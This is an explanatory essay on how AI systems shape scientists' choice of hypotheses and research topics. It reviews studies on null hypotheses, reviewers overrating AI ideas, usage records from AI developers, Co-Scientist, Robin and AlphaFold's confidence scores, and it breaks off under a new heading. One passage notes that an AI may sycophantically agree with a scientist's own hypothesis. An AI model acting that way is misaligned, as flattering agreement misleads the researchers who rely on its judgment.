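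Bao and colleagues suspect that models rarely propose null hypotheses because published research rarely includes them. They also tested whether the cause was the later stage of training, which teaches models to follow instructions. After that stage, Qwen3-4B proposed 71% fewer null hypotheses and Ministral-3B 91% fewer, but OLMo-3-7B proposed 3% more. Later training may contribute in some models, but it can't be the whole explanation.

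### How varied suggestions could still lead to narrow research

The models did better on variety. Those that answered immediately tended to propose similar hypotheses. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, proposed a wider range that did not differ significantly in variety from human authors' hypotheses.

The study did not establish why reasoning helped. A model that reasons first may be able to discard an obvious first idea and look for another. Instructions to be creative and propose untested ideas may also have helped the models match the authors, who had only needed hypotheses that suited their papers.

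Greater variety in the hypotheses did not mean more null hypotheses. Two of the reasoning models, o1 and o3, were among the models that proposed null hypotheses least often. A reasoning model could therefore give a researcher a varied list of mechanisms that leaves out the possibility of no effect.

Scientists' choices can also narrow a varied set of hypotheses. Suppose 20 laboratories ask an AI about the same disease and each gets five hypotheses. Every list includes the same enzyme, and the other four hypotheses on each list appear on no other, so the lists contain 81 different hypotheses. If all the laboratories pick the enzyme because it sounds most likely, they test only one of the 81.

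Bao and colleagues suggest that scientists' preference for probable and familiar hypotheses could explain why a study of 41.3 million papers links AI use to a narrower range of topics, even though reasoning models give varied suggestions. Their survey found this preference, but it did not track what the scientists went on to study or whether many of them chose the same thing.

Preferring probable hypotheses is reasonable when scientists want to find something that works, such as a drug target, but it is less useful for resolving uncertainty. A decisive test of a hypothesis with a 50% chance of being true yields one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no result can provide. If the chance is 95%, the test yields only 0.29 bits on average. Scientists may therefore be drawn to a hypothesis that scores 9 out of 9 for probability but learn little from testing it.

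### Null statements in 39 million papers

If AI is steering researchers away from null hypotheses, published papers might contain fewer statements that something has no effect. Bao and colleagues looked for such statements in the abstracts of 38.9 million papers in medicine and the social sciences, published from 2010 to 2025. On average, 74% of abstracts in medicine and 77% in the social sciences contained none.

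That share had been falling before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, possibly because of reforms that encouraged researchers to report all their results. It then rose in both fields, more so in medicine, where more papers involve AI. The researchers also represented each paper as a point based on its title and abstract. After 2022, the average position in both fields moved away from its 2010 position faster, and papers in medicine briefly spread out, then moved closer together.

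The timing is suggestive, but the analysis did not identify which researchers had used an LLM. The abstracts also don't show whether a null statement began as a hypothesis or was only a result. A shift towards larger datasets could reduce null results even if researchers' hypotheses stayed the same, because smaller effects can be detected in larger samples. In medicine, the decline of COVID-19 research could have changed the mix of topics at about the same time.

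The researchers tested whether AI editing was removing null statements. They had Claude Opus 5.5 polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019 without changing the content, and the proportion of null statements stayed the same, so editing alone is unlikely to explain the rise.

They also built a simulation to show how AI could increase the number of studies without adding as much knowledge. If *n* studies share part of their error, because they use the same tools or data for example, they are worth only this many independent studies:

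n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the studies' errors. The simulation assumes that a field without AI produces 3 studies of a question, whose errors have a correlation of 0.01, and these are worth 2.9 independent studies. With full automation, the field produces 30 studies, but the correlation rises to 0.20, so they are worth only 4.4. At that correlation, even a million studies would be worth no more than 5. Simulated knowledge peaks at a moderate level of AI use. But the numbers are illustrative, and the simulation also assumes that AI suppresses more null results, so it is not evidence that AI has these effects.

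### What happens when researchers carry out the ideas

Willingness to pursue a hypothesis is a poor measure of its value if attractive ideas often fail. Si, Hashimoto and Yang tested this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), using ideas for research on language models. In an earlier study, Si and colleagues found that experts judged AI-generated ideas more novel than those from human experts. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) notes that AI-generated ideas also tend to seem less feasible or less well grounded.

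The new study randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out one idea each. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote short papers about it. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the papers. The table compares these scores with the scores other reviewers had given the same ideas beforehand, all out of 10.

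| | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas' final scores were lower, but with only 43 projects, the differences were not statistically significant. The study therefore shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but it doesn't establish whether those ideas were worse than the human ones.

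Reviewers who saw only a proposal often assumed the method would work. Reviewers of the finished papers could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. In six AI projects, the researchers replaced the proposed human evaluation with a cheaper automatic one, but leaving out those projects did not change the conclusion. People assigned AI ideas spent less time on them than people assigned human ideas (94 hours compared with 113), though reviewers rated their code just as highly.

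In the study by Si and colleagues, scores given before the work correlated only weakly with scores given afterwards on most measures, and among AI ideas the more exciting proposals tended to produce less exciting papers. The ratings in the survey by Bao and colleagues also came before any testing, so the hypotheses scientists were most willing to pursue may not have been the best ones. However, Si and colleagues tested only ideas for new ways of prompting language models, all from an AI that is now more than two years old.

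### When is the machine's choice better?

Newer models can do very well when they see the result of each experiment before choosing the next. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting data for training a language model. The AI under test planned the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent always ran them. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on a single processor. At least two of 24 experts attempted each task under the same conditions, without AI help in planning, and the AI was compared with the best expert attempt.

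Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, it would need about 17 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40. An attempt cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including the expert's pay. For tasks like these, a researcher who chose her own experiment over the AI's would usually be making a mistake.

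The AI achieved this by tuning and combining known methods, without radically new ideas. When Jaffe and Sherburn had a model compare 540 of the AI submissions with the literature, it found no newly invented components in them or in the experts' submissions.

But *TasteVal* gave everyone a fixed problem and a quick, reliable score. When it withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The drop was not statistically significant, and the comparison favored the experts, who had worked with the scoring method. Still, the result suggests that an AI's advantage may depend on having a clear measure of progress.

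The models were also weak at handling noisy results. The strongest experts first measured how much a result varied between repeated runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. A researcher who lets an AI choose the experiments may therefore need to insist on repeat runs.

Letting an AI choose among hypotheses before anyone has tested them is harder to justify. Bao and colleagues asked several models to rate the hypotheses in their survey, and the ratings correlated only weakly with the scientists' ratings, at 0.35 or less. The models rarely gave very high or very low scores. In a separate comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave AI-generated hypotheses an average of 6.7 out of 9 for novelty and human ones 4.4, so a researcher who used it to screen ideas could favour those from AI.

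Training a model on experts' preferences improved its agreement with them. In 69% of pairs of biology hypotheses, a model that Bao and colleagues trained this way picked the one a scientist had rated more novel. By comparison, independent peer reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time. TASTE, a test from Anthropic, measures how well models match experienced researchers' preferences between AI safety proposals. But a model that matches experts' preferences may copy their mistakes, and Si and colleagues found that experts' early ratings were poor predictors of how ideas turned out.

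When experiments take few resources, researchers can test many ideas instead of guessing which is best. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a system that turned hundreds of AI-generated research ideas into code and ran them in parallel. With two Claude 4.5 models, it successfully ran more than 90% of the ideas for one type of language-model training. Biologists can't yet test most hypotheses about living cells this way, so they still have to choose which ones to test.

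Whether the biologist should follow the AI therefore depends on what she is choosing. If she already has good evidence that the enzyme is the target and wants a stronger compound, she has good reason to let the AI choose what to try next, because each experiment gives her a number to improve, much as in *TasteVal*. If her laboratory saw an efficiency gain like the one in *TasteVal*, a 40-day project would take about 17 days, and the time saved would cover most of a month-long test for DNA damage.

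If a researcher doesn't yet know whether an enzyme is the target, she can't learn from any score whether she is working on the right problem. Faster experiments would then help her only if some of them could show that the enzyme is not the target.

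## What do scientists who work with AI report?

Bao and colleagues recorded which AI-generated hypotheses scientists said they would pursue. Usage records show what scientists ask AI for in their ordinary work, and three large studies of such records appeared in autumn 2026. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed messages to ChatGPT. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas, Mateos-Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, combined conversations with Gemini and a survey of scientists. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) also draws on usage records and a survey.

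| AI system | Usage records | Survey | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | About 580,000 messages from 1,819 scientists | 251 of those scientists | Academics who had joined a free plan for researchers |
| Gemini | About 15 million conversations, filtered for scientific work | 637 scientists in the US and UK | Members of online survey panels |
| Claude | 207,049 research sessions | 528 scientists | Users of individual plans; the survey reached mainly active AI users in life and health sciences |

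All three studies come from AI developers, which have an interest in showing that their products help. The samples probably also contain too many AI enthusiasts. Scientists had to apply for the free ChatGPT plan, and OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) describes a lottery among eligible applicants for the first 10,000 places. The lottery makes members resemble applicants, but scientists who avoid AI don't apply. Hall (2026) points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the online panels behind the Google survey may have had too many frequent AI users.

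To protect privacy, the OpenAI and Anthropic researchers used software to sort the conversations into categories and looked only at the results. They could count requests for ideas, but they couldn't see how confident the answers sounded or what the scientists did afterwards.

### How often scientists ask for ideas

OpenAI's summary of *Science at the Frontier* gives as its headline figure that 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. A scientist needed to send only three relevant messages during the study to be counted, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese account of the report. The scientists sent about 320 messages each on average, so three would be about 1% of the average total.

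EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that generating ideas and hypotheses made up 4.2% of research sessions in Claude and 2.1% in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, or about 7,000 of 207,000 sessions overall. Anthropic estimates that researchers spend 7.1% of their research time on this kind of work, so it makes up a smaller share of their Claude sessions than of their time. These figures look very different from OpenAI's, but the two results are compatible because OpenAI counted people and Anthropic counted sessions. Most scientists may occasionally ask AI for ideas but spend far more of their time with it on data and drafts.

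The scientists in Anthropic's survey ranked generating ideas as the activity that matters most to research results. Anthropic suggests that some prefer to develop ideas themselves, or think AI isn't yet good at generating them.

The share could also be low partly because of how Anthropic counted. Its software assigned each session to a single task. If the biologist spends an hour cleaning data with Claude and then asks what might explain an odd result, the whole session probably counts as data analysis. The software also made mistakes, picking the right task 69% of the time in a test on 5,000 synthetic transcripts, according to a Korean summary of the study (박, 2026, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*). But it had more than 7,000 tasks to choose from, and some of its wrong choices would still have been in the right broad category.

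A small share of sessions can still have a large influence. One question about what to study could decide how a biologist spends a year, while a hundred sessions of data cleaning might not change her plans.

In the OpenAI study, scientists usually already had an idea or question in mind. In about 36% of the messages about ideas, they asked ChatGPT to refine an existing idea, and in about 35% they gave it a specific question to work on. They asked it to propose research questions in only about 23%. Liao and colleagues found that scientists often let AI suggest what to investigate when exploring a new direction, but typically brought their own question or idea when developing a specific project.

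A scientist who starts with her own hypothesis is less likely to anchor on the AI's first suggestion. But sharing that hypothesis makes sycophancy more likely, because the AI can agree with it, as the chatbot could in the number game.

Liao and colleagues also found that scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, meaning they asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output. This rate doesn't show whether scientists pursued an idea or how much they verified. "Make this paragraph shorter" could count as a follow-up to a draft, but an afternoon spent reading the cited papers wouldn't appear in the chat. More usefully, within the same kind of task, scientists followed up more often when the request required more scientific expertise. They may have been more careful with difficult work, or ChatGPT's answers may have needed more fixing.

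Nearly all of the surveyed ChatGPT users (98%) expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Of the reasons they gave, 52% were about finishing research tasks faster, 23% about finding more promising questions, and 14% about exploring a wider range of questions. These answers describe expectations, not observed results. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a summary of *Nature*'s news story on the study, reports that Liao called AI's effect on ideas an important unsolved question, including how many AI-generated ideas end up in finished papers.

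### More hypotheses than laboratories can test

In the Google survey, 41% of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. If AI made scientists consider fewer hypotheses, that backlog should shrink. The growth is partly explained by a shift in what slows research down: 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.

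Scientists can test more hypotheses even as their backlog grows. Suppose the scientists in a laboratory think of 10 hypotheses a year and test 5, which adds 5 to their backlog. With AI, they think of 30 and test 6, which adds 24. The share they test falls from half to a fifth.

The survey also didn't measure how different the waiting hypotheses were from one another. Twenty versions of the enzyme hypothesis would lengthen the biologist's list without adding a rival explanation. The survey didn't measure the hypotheses' quality either, though Codreanu, one of the report's lead authors, told Gamble (2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*) that he suspects many of them are worth considering.

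A long queue could make it rational to accept more AI answers without testing them. The biologist's break-even probability was 90% when her test cost $10,000 and a mistake cost $100,000. If the test also delayed another experiment worth $15,000 to her, its total cost would be $25,000 and the break-even probability would drop to 75%. She would then skip some tests she used to run, even if the AI sounded no more confident than before. A study that found less testing among AI users would therefore need to rule out a full laboratory as the cause before attributing the difference to confident answers.

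Scientists report checking what AI gives them. Respondents to the Google survey saved nearly seven hours a week on average. Of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking AI outputs, and 46% spent more than a quarter, which is an hour and 45 minutes for someone who saves seven hours. In the OpenAI survey, the most common difficulty was the time needed to check and correct outputs, named by 45.4% of respondents.

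But time spent checking is a poor measure of mistakes caught. The mammogram readers in the study by Taib and colleagues looked at the images almost as much with AI as without it, but caught fewer of the cancers that the AI missed. According to Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, whom 许 quotes, people also judge their own productivity badly, and AI enthusiasts are especially bad at it. They could also misjudge how well they check.

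How scientists check AI answers also varies by field. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, while a biologist has to make a protein and test it in living cells to see whether an AI predicted its function correctly. Scientists in health and life sciences reported spending the largest share of their saved time on validation. In experimental work, the same test can be both a check on the AI and part of the backlog.

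### Broader agendas and safer projects

Most respondents to the Google survey said AI had broadened research agendas and raised ambitions in their field, but nearly half said it encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work.

A scientist's agenda can widen even as her projects become safer. Suppose the biologist used to spend all her time on how cells sense crowding, a project with a 30% chance of a publishable result. With AI's help, she now runs three projects instead, on the enzyme, DNA repair and cell metabolism. Each is a routine extension of known work with an 80% chance of a publishable result.

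The two survey results also concern different things, the breadth of research agendas and the choice of individual projects. Codreanu told Gamble that AI can help a field by connecting literature from several disciplines, which may inspire more ambitious plans, but that an individual choosing a project faces other pressures. The biologist may read about a promising method from materials science and still choose the enzyme study because she can finish it this year. The results may also come partly from different people. If 55% of respondents reported broader agendas and 45% reported safer projects, it is possible that nobody reported both.

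The answers about safer projects probably deserve more weight, because scientists know their own projects firsthand, while their view of the field depends on what they read and hear. The result also doesn't make the company that published it look good.

However, it doesn't show that confident answers caused the shift. AI makes some work easier, such as analysing a standard dataset with well-known methods, and a researcher who follows Peirce's advice will do more of whatever has become easier, so even a perfectly calibrated AI could have the same effect. Bao and colleagues found that scientists already favour hypotheses that seem probable, so stated confidence might add to the effect if AI answers are worded most confidently when they concern well-studied mechanisms. Separating the two causes would require a survey that asks scientists why they chose each project, or an experiment that varies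 how confidently the advice is worded.

### A machine that matched an unpublished answer

The best-known laboratory case involves Google's AI Co-Scientist, a system in which several AI agents propose, debate and rank hypotheses. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) describes how Google asked José Penadés and Tiago Dias da Costa, microbiologists at Imperial College London, to try it before its launch. They asked it how a type of virus spreads its genetic information, a question their laboratory had already answered in unpublished work. The system proposed the hypothesis they had tested and confirmed, along with several ideas that weren't very good.

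In this case it was the scientists who had stayed too close to their first ideas. They had taken a very long time to reach the answer, and Costa thought they had got stuck in one way of thinking. The idea seemed fairly obvious in hindsight.

One objection is that earlier published work already pointed towards the answer. Penadés thought the system had put together findings from years of published research and worked out what the next one should be. He and Costa came to see it as an extremely powerful search engine. People who already know the answer may also hint at it in how they phrase their question.

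The objection weakens the case as evidence of originality, but it matters less for choosing the next study. The microbiologists also had access to the pieces, and they took a long time to put them together. A system that does this sooner could save a laboratory years, even if it never produces an idea that goes beyond the literature.

A greater weakness is that Penadés and Costa could recognise the right hypothesis because they already knew it. A laboratory that didn't know it would have had to choose which idea to test first. If the system had offered five ideas and each took a year to test, a team testing them one at a time in random order would have needed three years on average to reach the right one. The case tested whether the right answer was on the list, but not whether scientists would have picked it or whether confident wording would have led them to a weaker idea.

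A success like this should be weighed against the suggestions that went nowhere. Some evidence comes from the physicist Mario Krenn, who trained an AI on millions of papers and sent personalised research ideas from it to more than 100 colleagues at the Max Planck Society. They gave most of the ideas the lowest score, 1 out of 5, and about a quarter of them a 4 or 5. Even these scores may be too high, because at least one sceptic, the Earth systems scientist Ana Bastos, refused to take part.

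### The opposite of what the laboratory had in mind

Krenn had seen an unexpected suggestion succeed much earlier. In 2014, he and his fellow doctoral students at the University of Vienna spent months at a blackboard trying to design an experiment to produce a certain quantum state. He then wrote a program called Melvin to search for arrangements of standard laboratory parts, and left it running overnight. Melvin found an asymmetric design, although the state the physicists wanted was symmetric. His adviser, Anton Zeilinger, thought their own bias had made them miss it.

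Zeilinger liked the proposal and the group pursued it, though it took four more years to get the experiment working. Robert Fickler, who worked on it, told Quanta Magazine he felt the group could have found the design without the program, but admitted they hadn't.

Melvin was a search program, not a language model, and it produced a design without persuasive prose. The physicists judged the design on its merits and accepted it even though it went against their intuition. An LLM could present the same design with a confident explanation, which might persuade researchers to consider a good but strange idea, but could also persuade them to consider a bad one.

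After this one success, Krenn built more programs, but most of his colleagues went back to working at the blackboard.

### Who chose the experiments

In May 2026, *Nature* published papers on Co-Scientist and on Robin, a system that also analyses experimental data. *発見を導く経路*, *Nature*'s Japanese notice of the two papers, describes research as limited by how much people can read and absorb. Both systems address that limit. Many scientists in the Google survey, by contrast, said they were held up at the testing stage, where new hypotheses help only if someone chooses well among them.

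Thakur (2026), in *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next*, reports that researchers using the AI system Co-Scientist set the goal and decided which of its proposals to test. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, the system proposed existing medicines and other compounds as possible treatments. The researchers tested a selection on four lines of leukaemia cells, with non-cancerous cells as a control. One compound, KIRA6, worked best on the KG-1a line and less well on two others.

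These results reflect the researchers' choices as well as the system's. Suppose a system proposes 30 compounds, of which 6 would work. If researchers test 5 at random, they can expect 1 success. If they use their expertise to choose 5 and 3 work, the system will look better than it is. Any effective treatments among the other 25 will remain unknown unless someone tests them.

In an earlier study from 2025, also described by Thakur, researchers used Co-Scientist to look for drugs against liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. They tested 25 drugs on small lab-grown models of the liver. Of three drugs that the system had recommended because they affect gene regulation, two significantly reduced scarring. This is encouraging, but with only three drugs, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 9% to 99%.

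Robin made more of the decisions itself. Researchers used it to study dry age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. Its choices came in this order:

1. Robin proposed helping certain cells behind the retina to take up more debris, and the researchers ran the first experiments.
2. It recommended measuring gene activity in cells treated with Y-27632, a compound that inhibits ROCK enzymes. The measurements showed increased activity of a gene called ABCA1.
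3. It suggested two further drug candidates, ripasudil and KL001. The researchers later found that ripasudil also increased the activity of ABCA1.

Robin used data to decide what to measure next, which the biologist's LLM can't do if it only answers her questions. After first suggesting a ROCK inhibitor, Robin suggested another one, ripasudil, but also KL001, which acts on proteins of the body clock.

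The later result with ripasudil is still a kind of positive test. Two drugs that inhibit the same enzymes had the same effect on the gene ABCA1, which makes that effect more credible but doesn't show that ABCA1 is why the cells take up more debris. Researchers could test this by blocking ABCA1 and seeing whether the drug still works. Thakur also treats the gene as a clue rather than proof of how the treatment works.

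None of these cases shows what the laboratory would have studied without AI. Journals usually ask researchers to disclose that they used AI, but not which choices it influenced. *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (Trattner, 2026) proposes that researchers keep a short record of those choices while they work. If the biologist wrote down her own hypotheses before consulting the LLM, then noted what it suggested and what she rejected, others could see whether it had changed her mind.

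### The withdrawn study of a materials laboratory

A paper posted in November 2024 by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, appeared to offer much stronger evidence. It described a company that had supposedly given an AI tool to more than 1,000 materials researchers in stages, which let him compare researchers with and without it. The paper reported that those with the tool discovered 44% more materials and that the most productive scientists gained the most. Quanta Magazine at first suggested that these scientists had the intuition to discard the AI's worst ideas.

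In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT said it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. It called for the paper to be withdrawn from public discourse.

No outsider can tell whether this paper's figures describe what happened in any laboratory. The same figures could have appeared whether or not AI helped materials scientists, so they shouldn't change anyone's opinion in either direction. Readers can give less weight to a study with a small or enthusiastic sample, because its data still come from real events and they can estimate how far off the result might be. They can't do that with this paper. MIT's statement isn't evidence that AI tools like these fail.

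Experienced scientists may plausibly be better at rejecting bad AI suggestions, but this claim needs evidence from other sources. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues provides some, although its radiologists were judging images rather than deciding which material to make next.

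## Has the range of research topics narrowed, and did AI answers cause it?

Many scientists say in surveys that AI has moved them toward safer projects, but publication records show what they actually studied. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared papers that used AI with other papers from the same fields. The range of topics was about 4.6% narrower in the papers that used AI, although scientists who used AI published more and were cited more.

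That result is weak evidence about confident answers, because most of the AI in those papers analysed data and gave no advice. AlphaFold is more relevant because it gives a confidence score for each part of a predicted protein structure, and researchers suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of its predictions.

### Finding the papers that used AI

Hao and colleagues took 41.3 million papers, covering 1980 to 2025, from OpenAlex, an open database of research. They included biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, but left out computer science and mathematics, where much of the work develops AI methods instead of applying them.

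The researchers trained BERT, a language model, to recognise AI papers from their titles and abstracts. Its first examples came from eight AI journals and conferences. The researchers then used the model to find other publications that mostly carried AI work, and trained it again on papers from those. Twelve experts checked samples from every field, with three experts judging each paper. Measured against the experts' labels, the model's F1 score was 0.875 out of 1. An F1 score falls when a model misses AI papers and when it labels other papers as AI.

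The model classified 310,957 papers, or 0.75%, as using AI. Common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and convolutional neural networks, which often analyse images. LLMs were among the fifteen most common methods.

Hao and colleagues count a paper as AI research only if its title or abstract suggests that it used AI, and they acknowledge that they miss unmentioned uses. If the biologist asks an LLM what her compound does, tests the answer with an ordinary enzyme assay and leaves the LLM out of her abstract, her paper is counted in the comparison group. If chatbot answers had led many such researchers to the same topics, the comparison group would have narrowed too, and the measured gap between the two groups would have shrunk.

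### Measuring a range of topics

To compare topics, the researchers used SPECTER 2.0, a model that turns a paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers. The numbers work like coordinates, so papers on similar subjects should lie close together. For any set of papers, the researchers calculated the average position and then measured how far away the most distant paper was:

topical range = largest distance from any paper to the average position

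Suppose there were only one coordinate, and four papers had the values 1, 2, 3 and 10. Their average is 4 and the farthest paper is 6 away, so the range is 6. If the last paper were at 6 instead, the average would be 3 and the range would be 3, so a single unusual paper can double the range.

The researchers compared samples of equal size because non-AI papers are far more numerous, and a larger set is more likely to contain an unusual paper. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random from each field, compared their ranges, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median range was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers. AI papers also had a smaller range in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. They had lower entropy too, meaning they were spread less evenly across topics, so the result doesn't depend only on the most distant papers.

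The 4.63% is a difference in distance, so it doesn't mean that 4.63% of topics have disappeared. Some of the difference could come from wording. The classifier selects papers whose titles and abstracts mention AI methods, and SPECTER uses the same text to position papers. Two papers on unrelated diseases might lie closer together just because both mention neural networks.

The other main result concerns papers that cite the same earlier work. If *n* papers cite it and they cite one another *k* times, their engagement is:

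k ÷ (n × (n − 1) ÷ 2)

Ten papers could cite one another at most 45 times. If they do so 9 times, engagement is 20%. Engagement was 22% lower among papers that cited AI research, which in this example would mean about 7 citations instead of 9.

Hao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of "lonely crowds" that gather around popular topics without building on one another's work. A less worrying possibility is that researchers in unrelated fields cite the same AI paper for its methods. A cardiologist and a geologist, for example, may both cite it for its method of analysing images but have little reason to cite each other. The papers citing a given AI paper covered a range of topics 3.46% broader than those citing a non-AI paper, which fits this explanation. Hao and colleagues also point out that overlapping work can help with replication.

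### Did AI cause the narrowing?

AI use varied between topics mainly with the amount of data available. A topic's popularity, earlier citations and priority for funders made almost no difference. AI papers could therefore cluster on data-rich topics even if no scientist had changed topic.

Suppose a field has ten topics with 100 papers each, and only two of the topics have large datasets. Half of the researchers on those two topics start using AI but keep working on the same questions. The field now has 100 AI papers on two topics and 900 other papers on all ten. The AI papers cover fewer topics than the others, but the field is as broad as before.

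Now suppose AI draws researchers away from the other eight topics, so that the two data-rich topics grow from 200 papers to 600 and the rest shrink from 800 to 400. This time the field has narrowed. The AI papers cover two topics in both cases, so comparing them with other papers doesn't show which case occurred. To find out, we would need figures on which topics gained and lost papers, or on what the same scientists studied before and after they took up AI.

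Scientists who adopt AI may also differ from those who don't. AI users published 3.02 times more papers a year, received 4.84 times more citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. When Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, AI users still published more and were cited more. But scientists with similar early careers can differ in ambition or access to data, and the comparison didn't examine research topics. The researchers say they can't fully establish a causal link between AI adoption and scientific impact.

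The timing is the strongest reason to doubt that confident answers caused the gap. Hao and colleagues divided the period into eras of machine learning (up to 2014), deep learning (2015 to 2022) and generative AI (from 2023). Most of their evidence comes from the first two eras, and preliminary results for the third look similar. An LLM's tone can't explain why papers clustered before 2023, when researchers were using tools like support vector machines, which output a category rather than persuasive prose. LLMs could have added to the effect since then, which would fit with null statements becoming rarer in abstracts.

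Papers that use AI can also be more original than others while covering a narrower range of topics as a group. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI scored higher on two measures of novelty, though much depended on how researchers used it, and novelty was high when they adapted AI to the concepts of their own field. Papers can each differ from earlier work and still resemble one another, as the AI-assisted stories did in Doshi and Hauser's experiment.

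### AlphaFold's confidence scores

A protein is a chain of amino acids whose folded shape largely determines what it does. Working out one shape by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, Google DeepMind and a European laboratory released a database of AlphaFold2 predictions for about 350,000 proteins, including nearly all human ones. A year later it covered more than 200 million.

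Economists treat the release as a natural experiment because the predictions gave researchers much more information about some proteins than about others, and researchers hadn't chosen which proteins would get good predictions.

AlphaFold2 gives every amino acid a score from 0 to 100 for how accurate the prediction is likely to be around it. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, describe four bands:

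| Score | Confidence | What the prediction offers |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | Very high | Reliable positions for the protein's backbone and side chains |
| 70 to 90 | Confident | A reliable backbone |
| 50 to 70 | Low | Little to rely on, as this part may have no fixed shape |
| Below 50 | Very low | Typically a part with no fixed shape |

Higher scores go with greater accuracy, but a score of 95 doesn't mean a 95% chance of being right. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, cite a study by Terwilliger and colleagues that compared about 100 predictions with experimental structures. About 10% of the amino acids with scores in the top band were meaningfully out of place. Berkeley Lab quotes Terwilliger's warning that such errors make the affected parts unusable for detailed work such as drug discovery. The predictions also leave out other molecules that bind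 to a protein, so the biologist could look up the shape of her enzyme but not how her compound fits into it.

### More structures, but of familiar proteins

Hill and Stein found that researchers kept doing the experiments at about the same rate until at least early 2024, though they might have stopped if they had taken confident predictions as final answers. More than 60% of the structures submitted near the end of that period used data collected after the release, so researchers weren't just finishing old projects.

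Many researchers used the predictions to make experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method for determining protein structures, researchers usually interpret their data by starting from the known structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold2, this shortcut was about 40 percentage points less common for proteins with no similar structure on record than for other proteins. Afterward, the gap fell below 10 points. By the end of the study period, more than half of the structures in this group that used the shortcut and named a starting model had started from an AlphaFold prediction.

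To see which proteins gained, Mohnen and Gans followed 530,495 proteins from 2017 to 2025 and measured each one's coverage, meaning the share of the protein with a score of 70 or more. After the release, the number of new structures rose 41% more for a fully covered protein than for one with no coverage. Few proteins have close to no coverage, since the average is 87%. The difference between the best-covered and worst-covered quarters of proteins was 14%.

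The extra work went mostly into proteins that already had an experimental structure. Follow-up structures rose by 64% in the same full-to-none comparison, with strong growth in those showing a protein in a new shape or bound to another molecule. First structures did not increase, and researchers who took on a new protein tended to choose one similar to a protein already solved. Structures from previously unmapped protein families became less common.

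The estimate for first structures was a 31% fall, but AlphaFold2 probably didn't cause all of it. Mohnen and Gans ran a similar test on years before its release and found a decline then too. Researchers had already been running out of easy new targets.

A predicted structure supplies much of what a first experimental structure would show, so it makes that first experiment less valuable. It helps follow-up experiments, because researchers can use the predicted shape to answer a different question. A laboratory that skips a first structure for this reason may be making as sound a decision as the biologist who skips her test when the AI's confidence is 95% and well calibrated. But later AI systems learn from experimental structures, and the laboratory has little incentive to determine one from an unfamiliar family just to improve those systems.

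Hill and Stein's figures seem to conflict with this account. If researchers had moved towards well-predicted proteins, the average score of the proteins they solved should have risen, but it fell by about one point. Mohnen and Gans suggest that advances in cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen proteins, made it easier to study large proteins and those in cell membranes, which tend to have low coverage. Before any adjustment for such differences, new structures rose most among the worst-covered proteins. The 41% figure therefore depends on how well Mohnen and Gans adjusted for changes unrelated to AlphaFold2.

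Cavalli studied hiring, not research topics. Hill and Stein say that laboratories run by life scientists hired more computer scientists after the first version of AlphaFold in 2018, whereas Agrawal and colleagues mention the hiring of extra biologists. Either kind of hire could change what a laboratory can study, but neither shows which proteins it chose to study.

### The move into less-studied proteins

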